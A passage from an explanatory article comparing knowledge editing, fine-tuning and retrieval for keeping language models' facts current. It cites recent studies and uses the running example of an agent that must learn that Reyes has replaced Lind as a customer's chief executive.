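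The worked case already gives one reason, since every edit moves the values of overlapping keys, including the keys of earlier edits. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a deeper one. They ran 100,000 prompts through a model and recorded the vectors that each layer produced. These vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction, a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) gives a number σ, and the usual size of the signal in that direction is σ/√n, where n is the number of prompts. If an edit shifts the layer's output by c along the direction, the shift relative to the usual signal is

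R = √n |c| / σ

In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ is 537.5 in the strongest direction and about 0.000007 in the weakest. A shift of one millionth is negligible in the strongest direction, but in the weakest it is about 44 times the usual signal. If successive edits push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that some directions are extremely weak, which Ren and colleagues confirmed by measurement in several models. The second is that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to hold. The third is that the directions stay the same from one edit to the next, but their measurements show that the weak ones soon drift. They reply that drift only makes matters worse. They may be right, but the formula no longer predicts how much worse once the directions have drifted.

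A large R also isn't necessarily harmful. Ren and colleagues don't assume the weak directions carry meaning, and they call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis. Their data give some reason to doubt it. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in every layer they list for Llama 3.1 8B, yet about 80% of single edits succeeded. If an R above 1 meant serious damage, one edit should have been enough to break the model.

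The measurements look strange because the average shift in layer 30 is 9.00 for all three editors, with the same spread and maximum, even though the editors calculate different updates. The figure may reflect something common to every run rather than the edits.

As R rose over a run of edits, MEMIT's success fell (a rank correlation of −0.96), while AlphaEdit's success was only weakly correlated with R (−0.20). But both R and the damage grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The argument would also apply to continued pretraining, which changes weights too, yet Öncel and colleagues found that general test scores mostly held steady after it.

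In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give almost the opposite explanation, tracing the collapse to damage in the *strongest* directions of the weight matrices. Their add-on, REVIVE, protects those directions, and they report that it largely preserves general ability in runs of up to 20,000 edits. Both explanations could be partly right, since this one is based on the weights and the other on the vectors a layer produces. But if protecting the strong directions is enough to prevent collapse, the weak ones are unlikely to be the main cause.

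### Editing against a simple search

The table shows when each editor broke down in Ren and colleagues' tests. It gives the share of edited ZsRE questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in its own words, as judged by another model.

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
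| ROME | 80% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MEMIT collapses abruptly, so a team that tested it at 500 edits would have had little warning. AlphaEdit declines slowly on this model, but it scored close to zero after successive edits on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Editing can also make a model lose general ability. A reasoning model that averaged 53.5% on mathematics tests scored 50.7% after ten ROME edits and 0% after 100. With AlphaEdit, it scored 53.1%.

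Ren and colleagues also tested a retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which keeps each new fact as text and filters the search results before the model sees them. On the full ZsRE set, SCR answered 84% of the edited questions, 76% of the paraphrases and 46% of the questions whose answers followed from an edit. AlphaEdit scored 69%, 56% and 9%. The difference on the third type of question matters most for the supplier, whose agent has to work out from "Reyes is chief executive" who should receive the notice.

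The comparison favours SCR somewhat. Three of the paper's five authors created SCR, and its store held only the new facts, whereas a supplier's agent would have to search years of contracts and emails. SCR also changed answers to unrelated questions. Only 46% stayed exactly the same after the full run of edits, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit and 100% for GRACE, though GRACE answered under 3% of paraphrases correctly on Llama 3.1 8B. SCR had the best average in every setting, but not the best score on every measure. On single edits to Qwen3 14B, ROME answered 68% of the edited questions correctly and SCR 49%. Still, SCR's 37-point lead on questions that follow from an edit is too large for these factors to explain.

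Real changes often involve several facts at once. At Harrow, for example, Lind left and Reyes arrived on a certain date. Ren and colleagues tested such events, using GPT-4o to split each one into separate facts for the editors and giving SCR the original text. After successive edits, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 14% of the questions about the events with AlphaEdit and 53% with SCR.

An edit can also fail when a model reasons at length before answering. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, one such model began with "Dagobert?", questioned that answer, and settled on Clovis I. The edit had changed its first guess but not the rest of its knowledge. Both answers were false, so it was reasonable to question the edited one. An agent that reasons before it acts could revert from Reyes to Lind in the same way.

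### Repairs

Researchers who still favour editing reply that the worst results come from making edits one at a time with older methods. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) supports them. In its tests, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 successive edits, but editing in one batch still worked at 10,000. So the number of facts may matter less than whether they are edited successively or together. An operator could keep the original weights and a list of every correction, and redo the whole batch whenever a new correction arrives. That list would be an external store, though the agent wouldn't have to search it.

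How well batch editing appears to work depends on how strictly the answers are marked. Yang and colleagues also used MEMIT to edit 1,000 facts in a single batch. It scored higher than with smaller batches, but still below 30% under their stricter marking.

The negation tests also provide some of the best evidence that the failure after many edits can be fixed. Liu and colleagues modified the older editing methods to preserve earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, and made the changes 100 at a time. MEMIT then still scored 98.2% on direct completion after 2,000 edits, whereas Ren and colleagues had found that it scored zero after 1,000 edits made one at a time. The comparison is rough because the models, test sets and marking differ, but it suggests that forgetting earlier edits is easier to fix than ignoring the word "not".

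Newer editors can handle more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits. Both rely on "lifelong normalization", which keeps running statistics on the signals used to calculate edits and rescales each new edit to match. With normalization, updates stayed bounded in size and successive ones became nearly at right angles to one another. In the two-number case, edits at right angles don't interfere with each other. Removing normalization caused immediate collapse. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) change only a sparse set of components that they have traced to the fact being edited. They report that scores on MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics) held up after 3,000 successive edits.

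*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) proposes LightEdit, which uses a selector to retrieve the new facts a question needs and suppresses the knowledge they replace. LightEdit is at least half a retrieval method, so its success would be weak evidence for storing facts in the weights.

Most of these results come from the people who built the editors, but they make it hard to argue that editing must collapse after a few thousand changes, as one might conclude from Ren and colleagues' theory. However, a model that keeps its general abilities may still misuse an edited fact. It can keep its exam scores through 20,000 edits and still name Reyes when asked who does *not* run Harrow Foods.

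### A few urgent corrections

Editing is easier to justify when only a few facts have changed. Suppose the supplier runs an open model on its own machines, the next update is months away and three customers have changed their chief executives. In Ren and colleagues' tests, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit still answered more than 70% of the direct questions correctly after ten edits. Staff can also check all three changes by hand and restore a saved copy of the weights if something breaks.

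Even over short sequences of edits, results vary with the model. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests an editor called RoSE on sequences of 5 to 40 edits, using questions phrased as instructions. On Qwen2.5 7B, RoSE outperformed the other editors at every length tested and scored 64.9% overall at 40 edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 67.3% at 20 edits and fell to 59.2% at 40.

Even a single edit is often incomplete, which is a bigger worry than collapse. After one edit with each of the three locate-then-edit methods in the table above, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48–71% of paraphrases correctly, but only 9–13% of the questions that followed from the new fact. If Harrow were typical, the agent would probably name Reyes when asked directly and still get "Who signs for the company?" wrong. For three customers, the supplier could add three sentences to the agent's standing instructions instead.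 Editing is useful mainly where that isn't possible, for example when the model runs inside a product whose prompt nobody can change.

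## How does retrieval supply a current fact, and where does it fail?

An agent's standing instructions can easily hold three sentences about three customers, but not facts about ten thousand customers, and most of those facts would be irrelevant to any one task. With retrieval, the agent looks up only the few facts it needs.

### From documents to an answer

Suppose the supplier's store holds its contracts, its emails, a trade newsletter and Harrow's press release of 3 March. Software splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software saves each vector with its passage.

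When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software scores each passage by its cosine similarity to the question:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The dot product q · p multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Dividing by the two vectors' lengths removes the effect of length, so vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0. The software puts the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, in the model's context with the question, and the model writes its answer.

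Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show how an old passage can rank first. In this example, the first number represents how much a text concerns Harrow Foods, the second how much it concerns who runs a company, and the third how much it concerns anything else. The question "Who is the chief executive of Harrow Foods?" has the vector (1, 1, 0).

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
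|---|---|---|
| January newsletter: Lind is chief executive of Harrow Foods | (3, 3, 1) | 0.97 |
| 3 March press release: Reyes takes over, with a summary of Reyes's career | (3, 2, 2) | 0.86 |
| Contract: payment terms | (2, 0, 3) | 0.39 |

For the newsletter, the calculation is 6 / (√2 × √19) = 0.97. The newsletter scores higher because its wording is closer to the question, while the press release also covers Reyes's career. The documents' ages don't affect the scores, because the formula contains no dates. If the software passes on only the top passage, the model receives the statement that Lind runs Harrow and no sign that anything has changed.

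The same thing happens with real text. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", and a question about it scores almost the same against both versions. Even naming the version may not help. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a question about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform, also brought up passages from versions 14 and 16, which gave the function a different status.

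*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often retrieval ranks an outdated version of a fact first. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, and stores every version as a separate sentence. On questions about the current value of the 468 facts reserved for testing, cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and a standard keyword search did so 59% of the time. Picking one of a fact's sentences at random would have worked about as well, since the store held about two per fact.

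### Search by an agent

The pipeline above searches once, using the user's question as the query. *BlindToChange* (2026) contrasts this with agentic search, in which the model decides when to retrieve. The agent writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or acts.

To carry out the instruction "Send the contract notice" correctly, an agent has to read the contract, find that the notice must go to the chief executive, and decide to look up who that is. Its first search may return only the January newsletter and an email that mentions "the new leadership at Harrow". A careful agent would follow up the email with a second search and find the press release. An agent can therefore recover from a poor first result, which a fixed pipeline can't do, but it can also skip the search altogether.

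### The agent doesn't search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested commercial models that could use their vendors' web search. They asked each model 200 questions about news from mid-November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs, and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the others, which is close to ideal.

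However, some of that success depended on the question's wording. When a news question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98–99% of the time. Without a cue, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%. Mistral Small searched 34% of the time with a cue and 2% without one. It often chose "not enough information" without first searching for the information.

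The study is small, with one run per question, and its setup had some faults. GPT-5 mini, for example, never received the instruction, meant for all the models, to search only for current or obscure facts. The models are also at least a year old. But the test was probably easier than the Harrow case in one respect, because the news questions were about events the models had not been trained on, whereas the supplier's model already has an answer, "Lind", with no obvious sign that it might be wrong.

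"Who is the Pope?" is a similar question. According to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered "Francis" to European journalists after Francis had died and Leo XIV had replaced him. The question has no time cue, and the old answer had been right for twelve years. The error doesn't prove that the assistants failed to search, because a bad search could also have produced it.

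Asking the model whether it needs to search is not a reliable fix. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models' yes-or-no answers poorly predicted whether they needed a tool, and that asking changed how they behaved.

Training can also make agents search too much. In *SAAS* (2026), agents trained only on whether their final answers were right searched on every question they could have answered from their weights. The paper's training method cut this to 60.6% of those questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that how much searching is too much depends on the task, with a casual chat justifying less than legal research. A contract notice is closer to legal research, and the supplier could simply require a search before every notice.

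One search may not be enough if time passes before the agent acts. Suppose the agent correctly finds Lind's name on 2 March, drafts a notice and waits until 5 March for a manager's approval. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) studies this problem by judging a decision when the agent carries it out rather than when the agent makes it.

### The search doesn't find the fact

If nobody added the press release to the store, the agent may fall back on "Lind" or give up. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where every query failed and the model returned an empty answer, though without tools it might have answered correctly from its weights. An empty answer would be better than a letter to Lind in Harrow's case, but it would just cause a delay for a customer whose chief executive hasn't changed in ten years.

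A poor query can miss a fact that is in the store. *SciExplore* (2026) reports that agents often guess an answer from their weights and then search mainly to confirm it. A search for "Lind chief executive Harrow Foods" would probably find dozens of documents from before March, all of which agree. The agent could not tell from those results that it had missed a newer document.

Researchers disagree about how often search agents fail because they never retrieved the evidence they needed. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes only 22.8% of failures to this, and the rest to how the agents handled what they had retrieved. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that missing evidence was the main cause of error for five of six agents. Because all six used the same embedding model for search, the paper attributes the missing evidence to the agents' queries.

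The two papers disagree partly because they count failures differently. *SearchAuditor* assigns each failure one primary cause, while the other paper counts evidence as missing even if the agent found related pages but not the ones with the answer. The amount of searching also matters, since missing evidence caused 29–33% of failures in *SearchAuditor* among agents that searched little and 16–19% among those that searched a lot. Both papers study long research tasks, so we can't infer much from either figure about looking up one name.

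### Old and new versions side by side

Most stores will contain both the newsletter and the press release. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, call retrieval systems "append-first", meaning that they add new facts next to old ones without marking which is current.

Old versions of a fact can mislead a model even when the search ranks the right passage first. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same top result for all 468 questions. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other kept them, so they appeared lower in the five results that the model read. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98% of the questions correctly with the old versions overwritten and 33% with them present. GLM-4.6 answered 98% and 68% correctly. Since the top result was identical, the old versions must have caused the difference.

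Showing the year of each statement almost removed the problem. Qwen2.5 14B then scored 98% whether or not the store kept old versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 96% with them and 97% without. Sorting the results by date without showing the dates was much less dependable. Compared with plain similarity ranking, one date order lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by 23 points and the reverse order raised it by 14.

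Longer contexts can also confuse a model, but *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of stale content. It replaced an unrelated statement in the context with an obsolete version of the fact, keeping the context the same length. Accuracy fell in both models tested, and every time a right answer became wrong, the model gave the obsolete value. The test used synthetic data and two models from the same family, but the result agrees with Murshed's.

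### The right passage, wrongly used

An agent usually sees a list of results with short extracts and has to choose which pages to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces a few failed runs by hand. In one, the results included three of the four pages that held the evidence, but the agent opened none of them and named the wrong mosque. In another, it opened a section containing the right answer, "Red", but answered "white".

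An agent could also misread Harrow's press release. A sentence such as "Reyes succeeds Lind, who led Harrow Foods for nine years" contains both names, and the agent could extract the wrong one. Agents don't reliably correct such errors by running longer. In *SearchAuditor*, agents made an average of 16.7 further tool calls after the mistake that decided the outcome.

### The agent's own notes

The notes that an agent saves between tasks can go out of date too. In February, the agent correctly writes "Harrow's chief executive is Lind". By April, Lind no longer holds the post, but the agent retrieves the note and sends the contract notice to Lind. If it then records "Notice sent to Lind, chief executive of Harrow, 10 April", the store has a second note with the same error, and this one is newer than the press release that announced the change. An agent that trusts the latest entry would then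 still identify Lind as chief executive.

To update a note such as "Lind is chief executive of Harrow Foods", the software has to recognise that "Reyes now runs Harrow" concerns the same fact, then change the note's value. Murshed tested a common approach, which overwrites the old statement most similar to the new one if the two are similar enough. This approach put the current value first for 86% of questions when statements used full names, but for only 51% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

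Overwriting also deletes the information needed to answer the auditor's question about January. Superseding keeps the old note but marks it as replaced, for example "Lind, until 3 March 2026, then Reyes". The search then has to take that mark into account.

Neither method helps if the agent never hears about Reyes, because nothing arrives to contradict the February note. An expiry date covers this case by requiring the agent to check the note again before relying on it after, say, 90 days. An expired note may still be true, and the right interval depends on the fact. A customer's bank details may need checking before every payment, while its founding year may never need rechecking.

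Murshed ran three memory packages (Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem) and a reconstruction of a published method, ERASE, on 150 of the facts. In the table, Qwen2.5 14B answers the questions and also manages the memory when the method requires a model for that.

| Method | What happens to the old fact | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | Stays beside the new one | 57% | 43% |
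| Mem0, newer release | Stays, because the update step is gone | 63% | 58% |
| Mem0, older release | A model decides whether to update it | 72% | 50% |
| Graphiti, default search | Gets a mark that the search ignores | 59% | 43% |
| Graphiti, marks respected | Gets a mark that the search uses | 89% | 77% |
| LangMem | A model updates it | 83% | 60% |
| ERASE | A model keeps, rewrites or deletes it | 87% | 81% |

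Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search ignored the marks. Mem0's newer release lacks the step that decides whether to update a note, so upgrading could make an agent's memory worse even if nobody changes the data. ERASE did best, at 98% with full names, when GLM-4.6 managed the memory. When Qwen2.5 14B managed it, ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13% of the facts, no version remained in the search results. This test is small, but it shows that features called "update" can do very different things.

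### Does agent memory replace outdated facts?

In Murshed's test, the new statement gives the new value outright, but people often mention a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers such indirect mentions with 400 scenarios, each inside a long history of conversations. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark then uses three kinds of prompt: a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request that assumes they do ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and a request for this week's commute plan.

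Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models tested, scored 55.2% overall. In the simpler scenarios, where both remarks concern the same thing, such as the user's home city, it identified the change 92% of the time when asked directly. But when a request assumed the old fact was still true, it rejected that assumption only 30% of the time. An instruction such as "Draft the notice to Lind, Harrow's chief executive" contains that kind of assumption.

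Five memory packages, all using GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5% and 18%, while GPT-4o-mini without any package scored 8.7%. Only one package, LightMem, beat the plain model. The comparison is a little unfair to the packages, because when the history was too long for the plain model, the researchers shortened it but always kept the two important conversations. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, so newer ones would probably do better.

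When new information arrived, LightMem's search for related notes found the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. Both versions stayed in memory. Even when LightMem later retrieved the new information for a question with a false assumption, its answer was wrong 99% of the time.

Chao and colleagues also built their own system, CUPMEM. When new information arrives, it labels each affected note as one to keep, retire, replace or treat as unknown, and it looks for indirect consequences, such as the effect of an injury on a commute. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 68.0%, but most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On planning requests, which are closest to what an agent does, it scored 32% in the simpler scenarios and 43% in the harder ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% with no memory system.

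### The work of keeping the store current

With retrieval, the model's developer no longer has to teach the model about Reyes, but someone has to keep the store up to date. The supplier's staff are responsible for its contracts and address book, publishers are responsible for their web pages, and the agent is largely responsible for saved notes.

Recording when a document was written may not be enough to stop a model from relying on it after it goes out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) shows that one outdated document can make a model abandon an answer it would have got right without it. The researchers also gave models the same guidance under two different current dates, one before and one after the guidance stopped applying. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also said when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5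 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format, while smaller models improved less.

Murshed found that showing the year was enough when models could see both versions and pick the later one. In this test, the models saw only the old document and couldn't tell from its date whether anything had replaced it. A store that might return the newsletter without the press release therefore needs an end date on the newsletter's claim about Lind.

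On 3 March, somebody at the supplier should therefore add the press release, correct the address book, and mark every copy of the old claim as valid only until that day. The dates must also be right. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking by date could favour outdated documents when the dates were wrong. Such errors are easy to make. If a colleague uploads the January newsletter again in April and the software records only the upload date, Lind's name will look newer than Reyes's.

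## Which method gives the most right answers in direct comparisons?

Keeping a store accurate takes steady work, which is worth doing only if an agent that searches gives more right answers than one with updated weights. Most of the tests so far covered one or two methods each and used different models, facts and marking, so their scores can't show which agent does better. In a direct comparison, the same models get the same facts by each method and then answer the same questions.

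Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first direct comparisons in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. They collected Wikipedia articles on events in the United States from August to November 2023, after their models' cutoffs, and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from them. They tested three open models with 7 billion weights. Mistral 7B scored 48% with neither training nor search, 50% after continued pretraining on the articles, 59% when the training text also included ten paraphrases of each passage, and 88% when it could search the articles instead. Orca 2 scored almost the same. Llama 2 did worse throughout, and training on the articles alone lowered its score from 35% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Retrieval also worked better on its own than combined with training. Mistral 7B scored 83% with both search and training on paraphrases, compared with 88%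 with search alone.

The news questions suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each one from a single passage that was also in the store. Ovadia and colleagues give this as the reason retrieval did so well on them. They also tested older exam subjects, where retrieval's lead was much smaller and depended on how many passages were in the context. On one version of the college chemistry test, Mistral 7B scored 54% with one passage and 47% with five, compared with 50% after training. The main results for these subjects include only the best of five passage counts for each test, so small leads there mean little. On the news questions, retrieval beat the best training by 19 to 31 points, which is too much to explain by the choice of passage count.

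### Half a million changes to Wikidata

A store of a few hundred news passages is easy to search. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested an update closer in size to a real one. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024, and turned the differences into WikiBigEdit, a test set of 506,035 question-answer pairs. They then updated five open models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, in eight steps. After each step they asked the original questions, reworded versions, versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate, questions that needed two of the new facts, and questions whose answers should not have changed.

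The editing methods failed early, as Ren and colleagues' tests of successive edits would suggest. On Llama 2 7B, ROME, MEMIT and a variant of ROME collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps new facts in added weights, lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits, or 2% of the test set, its accuracy had fallen back to about that of the unedited model.

Retrieval led by a wide margin. It correctly answered nearly all of the original questions, 78.6% of the reworded ones and 66.2% of those in a character's voice. The near-perfect score means little, because the store held the question-answer pairs themselves, so the search only had to match each question with its own copy. In the Harrow case, someone at the supplier would need to have written down "Who is the chief executive of Harrow Foods? Reyes." The reworded questions are a better test, though retrieval could still draw on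 short question-answer pairs, which are much easier to use than a press release that names both Lind and Reyes.

The store was also unusually clean, because it held the new values but not the ones they replaced, and Thede and colleagues had filtered out cases where Wikidata gave several values for the same thing. The search therefore seldom gave the models an old answer beside a new one, which is what caused errors in Murshed's tests. Even so, accuracy on reworded questions from earlier steps fell as the store grew. The right entries were still there, but there were more similar entries that the search could return instead.

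Retrieval barely helped with questions that needed two facts. For example, Wikidata records that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Which company makes the product that podcasts are named after?" doesn't contain the word "iPod", so a search on it is unlikely to find the second fact. The software retrieved two entries per question and found both of the right ones in only 10% of cases. Even then, the models did little better than they would have with only the first fact. An agent could read the first entry and search again for "iPod", but this test allowed only one search.

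Retrieval at most doubled the answering time. LoRA with merging did best among the methods that left that time unchanged. Thede and colleagues trained the small LoRA matrices on each new batch, then blended them with the earlier ones, using a weight of 0.25, so that one batch could not overwrite everything before it. Models trained with ordinary LoRA did better for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but then forgot so much that they ended at or below the accuracy of the untouched models on some measures. Models trained with merging learned more slowly but forgot almost nothing. Both versions of LoRA did better than the specialised editors but much worse than retrieval.

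### Facts that change several times

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tests whether a model can track how a fact changes over time, which WikiBigEdit doesn't. Its test is smaller, with 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. Many are successive values of the same thing, such as the world's richest person, a title that passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B, with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, answered correctly.

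| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One recent fact | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 |
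| Chronos (date-aware retrieval) | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

A question about several dates might ask for everyone who was the richest person at some point in 2024. A question about several subjects might ask which company's rising share price made Musk lose the title. Answering it also requires knowing that Ellison co-founded Oracle.

Training with LoRA came within ten points of plain retrieval on single recent facts, a much better result than training had in Ovadia and colleagues. But the trained model could rarely combine the facts it had learned. It answered 71.2% of the single-fact questions correctly, but only 4.1% of those that spanned several dates. Editing did even worse. When asked who was the richest person on five different dates in 2024, the model edited with WISE gave "Elon Musk" every time, which was right for two of them.

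In the first column, plain retrieval lowered Llama's score on older facts from 46.0% to 10.8%, mostly because of how the researchers set up the test. The store held nothing from before 2024, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved facts. A model following that instruction could not name Bill Gates as the richest person in March 2014, even if it had learned this in training. Its weights hadn't changed, so a different instruction would have restored the answers. LoRA's drop to 35.1% is a real loss, and its score on a set of general questions also fell, from 45.5% to 40.3%. The supplier could easily make the same mistake with retrieval, for example by loading only two years of contracts into a store and forbidding the agent to use anything else.

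### Ranking by date

Liu and colleagues built Chronos, the method in the last row, to handle dates explicitly. It first works out which people or things a question concerns and what period it asks about. Then it ranks each stored fact by

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · exp(−Δ/τ)

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the query and the stored fact. Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in question, or zero if the date falls within that period. The exponential term is 1 when Δ is zero and shrinks as Δ grows, at a rate set by τ. The number α sets the weight of similarity relative to the date. Liu and colleagues used α = 0.75 and τ = 180 days.

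In the earlier Harrow example, the newsletter had a similarity of 0.97 and the press release 0.86, so plain retrieval ranked the newsletter first. If the newsletter is dated 15 January and the agent asks on 10 April who runs Harrow now, the newsletter is 85 days old and the press release is 38 days old.

- Newsletter: 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.88
- Press release: 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.85

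The gap has narrowed from 0.11 to 0.03, but the newsletter still ranks first. If it dated from the previous October, it would score 0.82 and no longer rank first. A date-aware score can therefore still rank a recent, well-worded passage first even though it is outdated. The score works better for the auditor, who asks about January. The newsletter falls within that period and scores 0.98, while the press release scores 0.86.

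The formula is also conceptually flawed because it treats the days before and after the period alike. For a question about 1 March, the press release of 3 March counts as only two days away, although Reyes had not yet started.

Chronos can work despite a poor ranking because it doesn't rely on the top result. It retrieves four facts per query, prompts the model to add relevant events from its own memory, and may search again for anything that seems missing. It then lists everything in date order, with the dates shown, and adds a separate timeline for each person or thing. Murshed's results suggest that showing the dates matters a good deal.

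Liu and colleagues removed Chronos's steps one at a time, using GPT-4o, to see which mattered. Without the date-aware ranking, accuracy on single recent facts fell from 96.3% to 92.0%. On questions about several subjects it fell from 71.2% to 59.3%, but there were only 59 such questions, so the difference is seven answers. Without the step that consults the model's memory, accuracy on facts from before 2024 fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. Chronos's good score in the first column of the table therefore comes from letting the model use what it had already learned, and ranking by date contributes almost nothing to it.

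### Two studies where training won

Yang, Song and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (January 2026). They wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, each meant to need several pieces of information, and tested three models with 7 billion weights each. Mistral 7B scored 28% without retrieval or further training, 32% after continued pretraining on the event articles, 65% with retrieval and 81% after fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. The methods ranked in the same order for the other two models.

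The training questions explain much of this. Yang and colleagues cut the event descriptions into short pieces and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each write two questions about every piece. They trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so a fine-tuned model had often trained on questions about the same event, and sometimes perhaps on nearly the same question. It had also trained on the multiple-choice format, while the model with retrieval had three examples of the format in its prompt.

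This can be a fair method, since the supplier could have a model write questions about Harrow's press release and train on those. Abonizio and colleagues also found question-answer text useful. But it works only as far as somebody foresees what the agent will need to know. The gain of four to seven points from continued pretraining is a better guide to what happens when a developer just adds the news to the training text.

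Training also beat retrieval on a medical test. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) took comparisons of cancer treatments from clinical trials, such as the finding that one drug combination is inferior to another for colon cancer. They applied 283 updates from 2025 onwards in weekly batches, using twelve methods on five models of 4 or 8 billion weights. The models had to answer "superior", "inferior" or "no difference". Further training raised accuracy on the updated comparison by an average of 49 points, and by 36 points when the question was paraphrased. The best retrieval method on the original question was keyword search, which gained 11 points. Retrieval gained almost nothing on any of the other questions.

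The search was the weak part here. It put the right text among the top three results only about 40% of the time. Models gained between 20 and 50 points, depending on the task, when given the correct evidence directly in the context. A search that succeeds 40% of the time should deliver about 40% of that gain, or 8 to 20 points, and the 11-point gain on the original question falls within that range. But this doesn't explain why retrieval gained nothing on the other questions, so the models must also have used the search results poorly. Letting models of this size direct their own searches didn't help much.

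The training figures also need some discounting. Thede and colleagues compare the score on the original questions to accuracy on a training set, because the models had already learned from those same comparisons. When the order of the treatments was reversed, which is a harder test, the gain from training fell to 19 points. Some of that gain may have been easy to achieve, because neither treatment was better in 43% of the comparisons in the full benchmark, and for those the answer is the same in either order. Trained models also lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates as new batches arrived, although the loss was smaller with a method that replayed old examples.

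Retrieval results differ so much between WikiBigEdit and MedKIT mainly because the search in WikiBigEdit looked for a copy of the question, while the search in MedKIT had to pick the right trial from many with similar drug names. Searching the supplier's contracts and emails probably falls somewhere between these two tasks. Before choosing a method, its staff could write a hundred questions about their own customers and count how often the search finds the right document. If it does so for only 40% of the questions, better search will probably help more than a better model.

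### A current commercial model with and without search

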